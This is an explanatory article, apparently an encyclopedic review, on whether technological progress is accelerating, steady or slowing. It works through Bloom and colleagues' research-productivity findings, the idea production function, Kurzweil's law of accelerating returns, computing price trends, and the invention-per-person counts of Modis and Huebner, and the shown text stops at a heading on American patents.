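# Is Technological Progress Accelerating, Steady or Slowing? The Debate over Falling Invention per Person

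## What is being measured, and the shapes progress could take

Technological progress is growth in what people can make or do with a given amount of labour and equipment. Economists, historians and forecasters have disagreed for decades over whether it is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. Forecasts of what automated research would do to the economy depend on the answer. Much of the argument concerns the fact that the United States devotes far more people and money to research than it did in 1930, yet its economy grows no faster.

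Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. If productivity growth had risen in proportion to research effort, a rate of 1.5% a year would have become almost 35%. Income per person has grown more steadily, at around 2% a year for the past 150 years, according to Jones (2022) in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

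### Inventions, productivity and research effort

An invention is a new and usable device, material or method. A patent is a legal right that a government grants an inventor for a limited term to stop others from making or selling the invention without permission. Patents are appealing as a measure of invention mainly because they are easy to count, but a patent count leaves out the many inventions that are never patented and includes many patents that cover very little.

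Growth economists usually write about ideas instead, a broader category that includes seed varieties, computer programs and better ways to run a warehouse. Ideas interest them because they do not run out with use. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write their spreadsheet program only once. So income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person.

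Economists measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which they write as A. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress, describes it as roughly a technology multiplier on capital and labour. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as a residual, by subtracting the growth that capital and labour account for from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours of work by 1% and the capital stock by 3%. Labour receives about two-thirds of income and capital about one-third. With those shares as weights, the two inputs account for roughly 1.7 percentage points of output growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

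TFP is a residual, so it includes everything left over from the subtraction, not only invention. If workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises even if nobody has discovered anything. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that reasonable corrections would not overturn their main result.

Research effort, written S, is the effective number of researchers. It is estimated as national investment in intellectual property (mostly research and development, but also software, books, music and films) divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If such a graduate earns $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $20 million a year counts as 200 researchers, whatever mix of people and equipment it buys. This method also makes some allowance for talent, because if laboratories hire less able people as they expand, those people earn less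 and add less to the total.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, note that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity, and that the data are usually missing before the Second World War. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of Stanford, who wrote the 2022 review.) If salaried work in laboratories replaced tinkering in workshops, part of the 23-fold rise is a change in what gets counted. But growth did not rise at all, so that part would have to be very large to remove the puzzle.

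Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 5% a year. Most of the fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

This finding depends on counting an idea as a *percentage* improvement in productivity, so it does not mean that a modern scientist is one forty-first as inventive as a scientist in 1935. Suppose 100 researchers raise A from 1.00 to 1.02 in one year, and two generations later another 100 raise it from 2.00 to 2.02 in one year. Both groups added the same amount, but the earlier group produced growth of 2% and the later group 1%, so research productivity halved. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and remark that a more accurate title for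 their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

People in this debate mix up three quantities: total inventions per year, inventions per person (the invention rate per capita), and growth per researcher (research productivity). These can move in different directions. An imaginary country starts with 100 million people, 10,000 researchers and 100 important inventions a year, and its total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1.5% a year. A century later it has 300 million people, 200,000 researchers and 200 important inventions a year, and TFP still grows by 1.5%. Total inventions have doubled, but inventions per person have fallen by a third, from 1 per million people to 0.67, and growth per researcher has fallen by 95%. Someone could cite these figures as evidence of either a boom or a collapse in invention, even though technology is improving at the same rate as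 before.

A fall in inventions per person does not by itself slow growth, because everyone can use the same invention. Growth depends on the total flow of inventions and on how much each one adds. In the imaginary country, each invention adds half the percentage gain it used to, which a count of inventions would not show.

### Four curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage each year. At 1.5% a year, technology doubles about every 46 years, and the amount added rises each year because the same percentage applies to a larger base. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the path is a straight line.

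Algebraic growth follows a power of time. In the simplest case, technology gains the same amount every year, which makes a straight line on an ordinary chart. The percentage growth rate falls because the same amount is added to a larger base. If A starts at 1 and gains 0.025 every year, it grows by 2.5% at first and by 1.25% once it has doubled, forty years later. Jones and colleagues think American TFP has followed roughly this path since 1947. If A instead grows with the square of time, the yearly gains get larger, and if it grows with the square root, they get smaller. In all these cases the percentage rate falls towards zero, but A keeps rising without limit.

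In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the level rises. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No economy can grow to infinity, so anyone who fits a hyperbolic curve to history has to expect the pattern to break before that date.

Logistic growth is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first because the ceiling is far away. Yearly increments grow until the level is halfway to the ceiling, then shrink. The percentage growth rate falls to zero as the level approaches the ceiling.

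A constant percentage growth rate suggests exponential growth, and a rising one suggests hyperbolic growth. A falling rate could mean either algebraic growth that continues forever or logistic growth that is about to flatten.

### The idea production function

Economists link research effort to technology with an equation that they call the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

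*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that applies the equation to growth under AI, writes it in this form. The left side is the percentage rate at which technology improves. On the right, the constant α sets the scale and does not determine the shape of the path.

In the term S^λ, S is the number of researchers, and the exponent λ reflects how much they duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.75 a doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.7, and at λ = 0.5 by about 1.4, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are already doing.

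Most of the dispute is over the term A^(−β). The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how much harder a given percentage gain becomes as technology advances. If β = 0, gains get no harder, and a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. If β = 3, roughly Jones's reading of the data for the whole US economy when λ = 1, doubling A cuts that growth rate to an eighth.

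"Harder" can mean that percentage gains take more work or that absolute gains do. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A separates the two meanings. The left side becomes the absolute amount that technology gains in a year, and the exponent on A becomes 1 − β, which economists often write as φ. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, and percentage gains get harder while absolute gains get easier, because earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. When β is above 1, φ is negative, and absolute gains get harder too. Economists call this "fishing out", after a pond where the easy fish are caught first. When β is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, so past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones.

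### A fixed number of researchers

The cleanest way to see what β does is to hold research effort constant. Then α × S^λ is just a number. If A = 1 at the start, that number equals the initial growth rate, g0, and the equation reduces to

growth rate of A = g0 × A^(−β)

λ no longer matters, since the number of researchers never changes. Integrating gives the whole path:

A(t) = (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β)

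and the growth rate at time t is g0 / (1 + β·g0·t). At β = 0 the formula for A would require a division by zero, but as β shrinks towards zero the path approaches the ordinary exponential, e^(g0·t).

Every path in the table below starts at A = 1 with growth of 1.5% a year, so the rows differ only in β.

| β | Shape of the path | A after 25 years | A after 100 years | Growth rate in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
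| −0.5 | Hyperbolic; infinite after about 133 years | 1.51 | 16 | 6.0% |
| 0 | Exponential | 1.45 | 4.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | Algebraic, with growing increments | 1.41 | 3.1 | 0.86% |
| 1 | Algebraic, a straight line | 1.38 | 2.5 | 0.60% |
| 3 | Algebraic, with shrinking increments | 1.29 | 1.8 | 0.27% |

With fixed research effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the previous one. On the exponential path (β = 0), every doubling takes 46 years. On the straight line (β = 1), the first doubling takes 67 years and the second takes 133. At β = 3, the first takes about 156 years and the second takes more than 1,200. At β = −0.5, the intervals shrink from 39 years to 28 to 20, and infinitely many doublings fit into 133 years.

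Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, showed that this family of paths covers the entire range between exponential growth and complete stagnation. They call it "regular growth", meaning that the growth rate declines at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. They call the constant of proportionality, β, the damping coefficient. Growth is exponential when β = 0 and approaches stagnation as β goes to infinity. They exclude negative values of β, except to describe passing phases, because those values lead to infinite output in finite time.

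They objected to growth theorists treating anything less than exponential growth as a standstill. World population cannot grow forever, so if lasting exponential growth needs a growing number of researchers, the percentage growth rate must eventually fall towards zero. Many readers took that to mean that progress would stop. On the straight-line path in the table, the growth rate also falls towards zero, but technology is still two and a half times as good after a century and four times as good after two.

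In the working-paper version, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) fitted the formula to data on income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. Damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, with initial growth of 2.3% a year in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, with initial growth of 12.4%. These values imply growth of about 1.9% in the United Kingdom and 1.3% in Germany fifty years later. The fit was very close, but it is weak evidence about technology, because Germany in 1951 was rebuilding after a war, and an economy that catches up and then settles into steady exponential growth produces much the same curve. The three economists do not claim that regular growth describes the data better than such a transition.

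The formula also gives absurd results when run backwards. On the straight-line path with g0 = 1.5%, technology would have been zero 67 years before the start. Some theorists reject growth formulas for this reason. Groth and colleagues reply that a regularity need not hold in every period and may be specific to one epoch and its institutions. That seems right, but it also limits how far into the future anyone should trust the curve.

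The assumption of fixed research effort also needs some defence. In one model, people have to give up ordinary production to do research, the population is constant and β is positive. If this society discounts the future at all, it eventually moves every researcher into ordinary production, and technology stops improving. It continues research only if it gives future generations the same weight as the present one. In another model, workers improve their methods as a by-product of ordinary work, so progress continues even when people are impatient. Whether slow algebraic growth can last therefore depends partly on whether people must give up production to achieve it.

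Logistic growth is not in the table because it needs a ceiling, and the idea production function has none. For any finite positive β, A eventually passes any given level. An S-curve requires adding a maximum level by hand and making the growth rate fall to zero there. The difference can be very hard to see over a century. A logistic path that starts at A = 1 with growth of 1.5% and has a ceiling of 5 reaches about 3.1 after 100 years, the same as the algebraic path with β = 0.5. After 200 years the logistic path is at 4.6 and has nearly stopped growing, while the algebraic path has reached 6.3 and is still rising.

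Even an exponential path and a straight line take years to tell apart. Jones and colleagues roughly estimate that if an observer knew technology started out growing at 2% a year, and measured its level with a random error of about 1%, the two forecasts would differ by twice the error after about ten years. In practice, nobody knows the trend in advance and the trend itself shifts, so telling the two apart takes much longer. In the table, the exponential path is only about 6% above the straight line after 25 years.

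All of this assumes that S is constant, but it changed over the past century. If research effort rises with technology, growth can accelerate even when β is positive. We therefore can't infer β from an observed growth path alone. Steady exponential growth could come from a constant number of researchers with β = 0, or from a fast-growing number with β well above zero.

### Four readings of the record

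Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, is the best-known advocate of the view that progress accelerates because each generation of technology helps people build the next one faster. The physicist Jonathan Huebner has argued nearly the opposite, that the number of important inventions per person peaked long ago and has been falling since. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) argue that growth is exponential but takes more and more researchers to sustain. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) has grown linearly rather than exponentially, rising by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount changes only rarely.

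## The view that progress is accelerating

Kurzweil introduced what he calls the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most forecasters assume the current pace of change will continue, although the pace itself is rising. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the 2001 pace, but he expected that much progress to happen in about 25 years.

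### How the law works

The theory starts from the fact that people use existing technology to make new technology. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil summarised the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?*, they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation and automated factories to build it. Better computers therefore shorten the work of making still better ones. Kurzweil adds that separate improvements multiply. If a new kind of circuit doubles a chip's speed and a new way of handling instructions triples it, the chip becomes six times as fast.

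Kurzweil accepts that any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limit. A different paradigm then takes over. He counts five in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. *Moores Law over 125 Years* (2023), a blog post by a technology investor, extends the argument to data storage and bandwidth. It adds that the Great Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend in computing.

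A series of S-curves could still produce a constant percentage rate of improvement. Kurzweil argues that the rate rises because, as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on using it and on improving it, so it improves faster.

His equations make this explicit. W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N is total spending on computing. V is proportional to W. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to N × V, the total amount of computing power that people deploy. Putting the first relation into the second gives

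growth rate of W = c × N

where c is a constant. If spending stays level, computing power grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. It keeps getting faster but, unlike hyperbolic growth, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

This is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = 0 and spending in place of researchers. The feedback from tools to better tools produces only steady exponential growth, and all the acceleration comes from rising spending. The model assumes that percentage gains never get harder, which Bloom and colleagues dispute. Their figures make the assumption look badly wrong for the US economy as a whole, but computing could be an exception.

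### Milestones and machines

Kurzweil argues from history that major steps in evolution and technology have come closer together over time. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp-edged tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a major technological shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted milestones from fifteen different lists, with the age of each event on one axis and the gap before the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line sloping down towards the present.

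Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. If that continued for a century, the century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at today's rate. He put the twenty-first century at about 20,000 such years, because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up. He put the twentieth century at only 25. These numbers have no clear unit, since nobody has defined a year's worth of progress in a way that covers both the wheel and the World Wide Web.

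His evidence on computing is much better. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The line on his logarithmic chart curved upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would have made it straight. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

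Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically for this kind of curve. They used six series that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006. The series track data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, and all six include only technologies that outperformed every earlier one.

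Koh and Magee had fitted a constant rate of improvement to every series. Nagy and colleagues fitted the same family of curves that Groth, Koch and Steger used, but allowed β to be negative, so that the family included hyperbolic growth. They also allowed for the tendency of neighbouring data points to err in the same direction. In all six series the best fit was hyperbolic, and the difference from a plain exponential was statistically significant. Doubling times had shrunk over the long run. (The negative exponent doesn't show that research was getting easier, because spending on research was not constant.)

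This is good evidence that progress in information technology sped up, but it leaves open whether the acceleration continues. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials with one sudden change of speed between them. Both fitted about as well as the hyperbola. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the pair of exponentials did slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series. If computing changed speed once, perhaps around the Second World War, as the economist William Nordhaus had concluded from his own data, then the record contains a single increase in the rate of progress and no continuing acceleration. The hyperbolas imply a date at which performance becomes infinite, but the uncertainties were too large for that date to mean anything.

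Exponential improvement is also common outside computing. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes a later study by several of the same researchers, which compared two rules for forecasting technologies such as solar cells. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules fitted past data equally well.

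That result weakens the idea that technology improves at a pace independent of production. Suppose a product's cost drops by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and that total doubles every two years. The cost then falls steadily by about 11% a year. If cumulative production instead doubled every four years, the cost would fall by only about 5% a year, although nothing about the technology had changed.

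### The newest prices

Recent figures for computing prices show rapid growth but not a rising growth rate. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that the amount doubles about every sixteen months. His updated chart, covering 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means the percentage growth rate has been roughly constant. Sixteen months is also longer than the one-year doubling time he reported in 2001, and the curve he fitted then implied that the doubling time would fall to about eleven months by 2023.

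Other estimates show a sharper slowdown. *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that the price of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. A separate AI Impacts analysis, with data to early 2017, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a forum post in Kurzweil's defence, acknowledges recent estimates of doubling times of two to three years, but argues that a 2023 graphics card, added to Kurzweil's original chart, still continues the trend since 1900. A single graphics card is weak evidence against those estimates.

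| Source | Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | Around 2000 | 1 year |
| AI Impacts, long-run trend | Quarter-century before the slowdown | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3 to 4.8 years |
| Kurzweil, 2024 book | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years |

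The later estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Kurzweil tracks the best machine available at each date, and his latest entry is a Google chip that specialises in machine learning. The slower AI Impacts figure is for single-precision arithmetic, a general-purpose standard. Kurzweil has some reason to count specialised chips, since his theory predicts a switch to a new kind of chip when improvement in the old kind slows, but these chips lower the price of only some kinds of calculation.

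Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than he forecast. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay, compares his forecasts with the data in his 2024 book and finds that the forecast for 2023 was too high by a factor of about 100. At sixteen months per doubling, the industry would need about nine years to make up that difference.

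The gap widens for later dates. The 2005 book projected that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the figure was about 10^14 in 2023 and doubles every sixteen months, it would reach about 10^19 in 2045, ten million times lower than projected. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book, Kurzweil arrived at 2045 for the singularity largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation would disrupt society. In 2024 he kept that date, although hardware had fallen short of the projection he based it on.

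His broader forecasts have tended to predict change too early more often than they have been simply wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports two reviews by volunteers from the online forum LessWrong. The volunteers judged 42% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 true and 46% false. They judged 24% of his predictions for 2019 true and 67% false, but found that many of the failed 2009 predictions had come true by 2020.

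### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has used the same kind of milestone list to argue that change is about to slow down. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats an objection he first published in 2012, that people remember recent events better than distant ones and think the recent ones more important. This bias could produce the whole exponential pattern, and it would do so for an observer in any century. An acquaintance once told Modis that Facebook belonged on his list because it mattered as much as the Internet. Modis doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that anyone a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was.

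Suppose someone picks four events that happened a thousand years, a hundred years, ten years and one year ago. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, so the choice of dates alone makes progress appear to accelerate sharply. Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists guards against the quirks of one author, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share.

Modis no longer thinks this objection is decisive. The most important events probably stay on the list however old they get, and few people are likely to have forgotten one since the Renaissance. But grouping is still a problem. One entry on his list combines the Buddha, democracy, Euclid's geometry, the Roman Empire and iron metallurgy. These developments span so many centuries that they would probably count as several milestones if they were recent. He also sorts events into periods that get longer the further back in time they are,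 which pushes the older milestones apart.

In his other argument, he accepts that milestones have crowded together but argues that this will not continue, because exponential growth is often the early part of an S-curve. He reduces 128 events to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and treats them as equally important. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so milestones of equal importance must have added more complexity if the gaps after them were shorter. He then fits a bell-shaped curve to these amounts of complexity, since the increments of an S-curve rise and then fall. The curve peaks at about the present, so the gaps should start to lengthen. The fit to all 128 events puts the next milestones at about 2052, 2092, 2163 and 2310.

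Modis's forecasts have so far underestimated the acceleration. In an earlier publication he expected AI to become a milestone by 2033, and he now dates it to 2023. By his dates, the last three gaps between milestones were 55, 44 and 28 years, so they were still shrinking. This is a weak test because it rests on one event, and Modis chose both the event and its date. The slowdown he predicts is also entirely in the future. The milestones depart from a plain exponential only from the Renaissance onwards, which leaves five data points for estimating the position of the peak.

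Kurzweil had already answered the general objection in 2001. Critics often compare technology to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. He replied that technological progress creates its own resources, because each stage supplies more powerful tools for the next. Individual paradigms level off, but in computing new ones had already replaced old ones four times. He expected the physical limits on computation to become a problem only after the twenty-first century.

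Four successful handovers from one paradigm to the next make a fifth more plausible, but they don't guarantee that it will come on time or be as productive as the earlier ones. The slowdown that AI Impacts measured is roughly what a late handover would produce. The slowdown may be temporary if specialised AI chips are the next paradigm.

### What performance curves leave out

A performance curve tracks the results of research without counting the people and money it took. If a laboratory keeps doubling the speed of its chips every two years while its staff grows by 7% a year, growth per researcher halves every decade, but the performance curve looks the same as if the staff had never grown. The inputs behind computing did grow. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, and Bloom and colleagues found that Moore's law has needed ever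 more researchers. Kurzweil's own model also relies on rising spending. Smooth exponential progress in chips is therefore compatible with a steep fall in research productivity.

The total amount of computing in the world is even harder to interpret. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that humanity's computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. Its doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve. Growth did accelerate, but partly because people bought more machines.

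Kurzweil's choice of technologies is another weakness. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he picked favourable examples and left out the many technologies that violate his law. Passenger aircraft, for instance, are hardly faster than the first jet airliners. Even if his examples were typical of information technology, they might cover only a small share of what people produce. If computing is 2% of the economy and improves by 50% a year, while everything else improves by 0.5%, technology as a whole improves by about 1.5% a year. If computing then gets so cheap that its share falls to 1%, overall improvement drops to about 1% a year, even though computers are improving as fast as before.

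Productivity figures weight each technology by its economic importance, and they show no acceleration. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, American productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 (roughly 2.2% a year) but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019 (roughly 1.6% a year). It rose by 36% between 1990 and 2004 and by 18% over the following fifteen years. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade and productivity had kept pace, productivity would have grown about ten times as fast in the second 35-year period as in the first.

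*The Moore's Law Update* (2024), another post by the same investor, even claims that Moore's law is the reason for economic growth. But American income per person was growing about as fast as it does today long before integrated circuits existed.

A better defence is that the share of fast-improving technologies could rise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes writers who expect this. One book describes almost every part of medicine as already being an information technology, and another predicts that digital processes will improve exponentially but that batteries, which are chemical devices, will not. If computers took over enough of the work in slow-improving fields, including research itself, overall growth could accelerate even if computing improved at a constant rate. The productivity figures to 2019 show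 no sign of this, but they come from a period when computers did little research on their own.

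## The view that invention per person peaked long ago

Performance curves cover only a few technologies, and productivity figures include changes that have nothing to do with invention. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) tried to avoid both problems by counting important events in the history of technology. He concluded that the number of such events per person peaked in 1873 and had fallen ever since. He also concluded that by 2004 the world was 85% of the way to a limit on technology, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the fall.

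### What Huebner counted

Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 events. He used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, divided the number in each year by world population, and called the result the rate of innovation. It is close to the rate of invention per person, except that the list also includes scientific discoveries.

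The rate of innovation per person was highest in the decade around 1845. It tended to fall during major wars, including both world wars. It also declined over the twentieth century as a whole, despite more schooling, major advances in science and the invention of the computer. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than innovation.

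Huebner interpreted the decline by comparing two imaginary worlds. In a world without limits, every new technology gives people more to build on, so the rate of invention per person should rise exponentially. In a world with a limit, technology follows an S-curve, so the rate follows a bell curve. He meant an economic limit. A canal across the continental United States, for example, is physically possible, but nobody could justify the cost. Since the measured rate had fallen, he concluded that the real world has a limit and is close to it.

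This comparison leaves out a third possibility, that population growth sustains the total number of inventions while the number per person falls. Huebner's own formula describes this for most of the period since 1873.

### Working the formula

Huebner fitted this equation to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

r = k1 × P^k2 × exp(−k3 × [P^k2 × (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The best fit had k1 = 15.11, k2 = 0.3078, k3 = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. With a constant population, the equation gives a bell curve centred on 1832. A larger population makes the curve taller and narrower. Population growth moves the peak from 1832 to 1873.

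If world population was 1.4 billion in 1873, P^k2 is 1.109. Multiplying that by 41, the number of years from μ to 1873, gives 45.5. Squaring 45.5 and multiplying by k3 gives 0.036. The exponential factor is therefore 0.965, and r is 15.11 × 1.109 × 0.965, or about 16. For 2000, Huebner's population figure of 6.12 billion gives an r of about 6.

| | 1873 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1.4 billion | 6.12 billion |
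| P^k2 | 1.109 | 1.746 |
| Years since 1832 | 41 | 168 |
| Exponential factor | 0.965 | 0.225 |
| Events per year per billion people | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Events per year, whole world | 23 | 36 |

Events per person fell by 63%, but the yearly total rose by about 60%. The effect on growth depends on how much each event improves technology. If each adds 0.05%, technology grew by 1.1% in 1873 and by 1.8% in 2000. On that assumption, exponential growth sped up even though the average person became much less inventive.

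Huebner instead assumed that every event adds the same fixed amount, so that the level of technology is the running total of events. Even then, his data show little sign of a slowdown. He fitted an exponential curve to the total from 1453 to 1873, which gave growth of 0.7% a year. Extended to 2004, that curve, which never levels off, reaches 90% of his supposed limit. His bell curve, which implies that technology is nearing the limit, puts the true figure only slightly lower, at 85%.

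Huebner also cited world income per person, which rose from $850 in 1900 to $8,175 in 2000, after inflation, or about 2.3% a year. He used these figures to show that his measure was conservative, because dividing events by income per person would give an even steeper decline than dividing by population. But they also show that living standards rose almost tenfold during a century in which, by his count, invention per person fell sharply.

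### Where the ceiling comes from

To find the limit, Huebner multiplied r by population and added up the result over all time, past and future. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting this equation to any list of inventions will produce a limit, whether or not one exists. The size of that limit depends on how quickly the curve falls after 2003, where there are no data.

The bell curve puts the world at 85% of the limit, with only about 1,300 important events still to come. If events per person instead kept falling after 2000 at their average pace since 1873, about 0.8% a year, and population stayed at 6.12 billion, about 4,600 events would remain, and the world in 2000 would have been at roughly 60% of the limit. But if population grew by 0.8% a year, the yearly number of events would never fall, and there would be no limit.

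The equation also has an odd implication for the total number of inventions. If population stays constant, the total over all time is about 6,400 events per billion people, whatever the population's size. A world of one billion could therefore make about 6,400 important advances, and a world of two billion about 12,900. Larger markets do make more inventions worth their cost, but Huebner gives no reason for the number to double whenever population does. A real limit on technology would presumably depend much more on what is possible than on how many people are trying to invent things.

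Huebner projected that technology would reach 90% of the limit in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also projected that events per person would drop below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three per billion people a year, in 2024, though he warned against taking the exact year seriously. With about eight billion people, that rate would still mean 23 events a year, as many as in 1873. His data end in 2003, so they can't confirm or refute these projections.

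He also suggested that the rate of invention is falling because people now receive more information than the human brain can process. If so, he thought, better information filters, artificial intelligence or genetic engineering might raise the rate again.

### Objections to the list

Huebner accepted that any list of important events is subjective, but argued that it is still useful if the compilers apply the same standards to every period. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, according to *entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005), a blog post with extracts from a *New Scientist* article on the dispute.

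A more specific problem is that chronologies have limited space. If a chronology gives each decade about the same number of entries, events per person will fall whenever population grows. World population rose more than fourfold between 1873 and 2000, so a constant number of entries would have produced a 77% fall in events per person, larger than the fall Huebner found. The number of entries did rise, but nobody knows how much it would have risen with unlimited space. Limited space creates a bias against recent events, the opposite of the bias that Modis described in lists of milestones.

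Huebner thought the list was too generous to recent decades. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and many of those missions added little to the first. These entries make up only about 4% of the events that his formula gives for those years, so removing them would not change much. But they suggest the compilers' standards varied.

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argued that innovation has moved inside machines, where historians don't see it. His example was the computation used to design a modern car and run its supply chain. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, a column for *Reason*, adds that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but use very different technologies. A list that records the invention of the car leaves out most of that difference.

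In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a repost of the *New Scientist* article, Huebner replied that an advance is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. That is reasonable for any single advance, but small advances compound. A thousand improvements of 0.1% each, none of which would deserve an entry in a history book, would make a product 2.7 times as good.

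Smart also suggested that a real decline could have a different cause: innovation naturally levels off as people get richer. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, relays his idea that once people have good housing and transport, they care less about new technology and more about personal growth. Invention per person would then fall because people wanted fewer inventions, not because they were running out of possible ones.

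Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected to dividing inventions by world population. He argued that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of that population. Suppose 500 million people in rich countries produce 20 important inventions a year, and a billion people elsewhere are too poor to produce any. The world rate is about 13 inventions per billion people. If the poor population grows to five billion, the rate drops to 3.6, even though the inventors are as productive as before.

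Some evidence counts against this explanation. The Adam Smith Institute's short blog post *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's series correlates closely with one that divides events from the same chronology by the population of developed countries only. It also points out that population growth has offset much of the fall in invention per person.

*A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), another blog post on the *New Scientist* article, reports that Modis expected a long, slow decline. It also quotes Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who wanted to replace the list with measures of capabilities such as transport speed, bandwidth and the cost of computation. He remarked that some capabilities had grown exponentially and others had not. His approach avoids arguments about which events matter, but someone still has to choose the capabilities.

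### American patents per head

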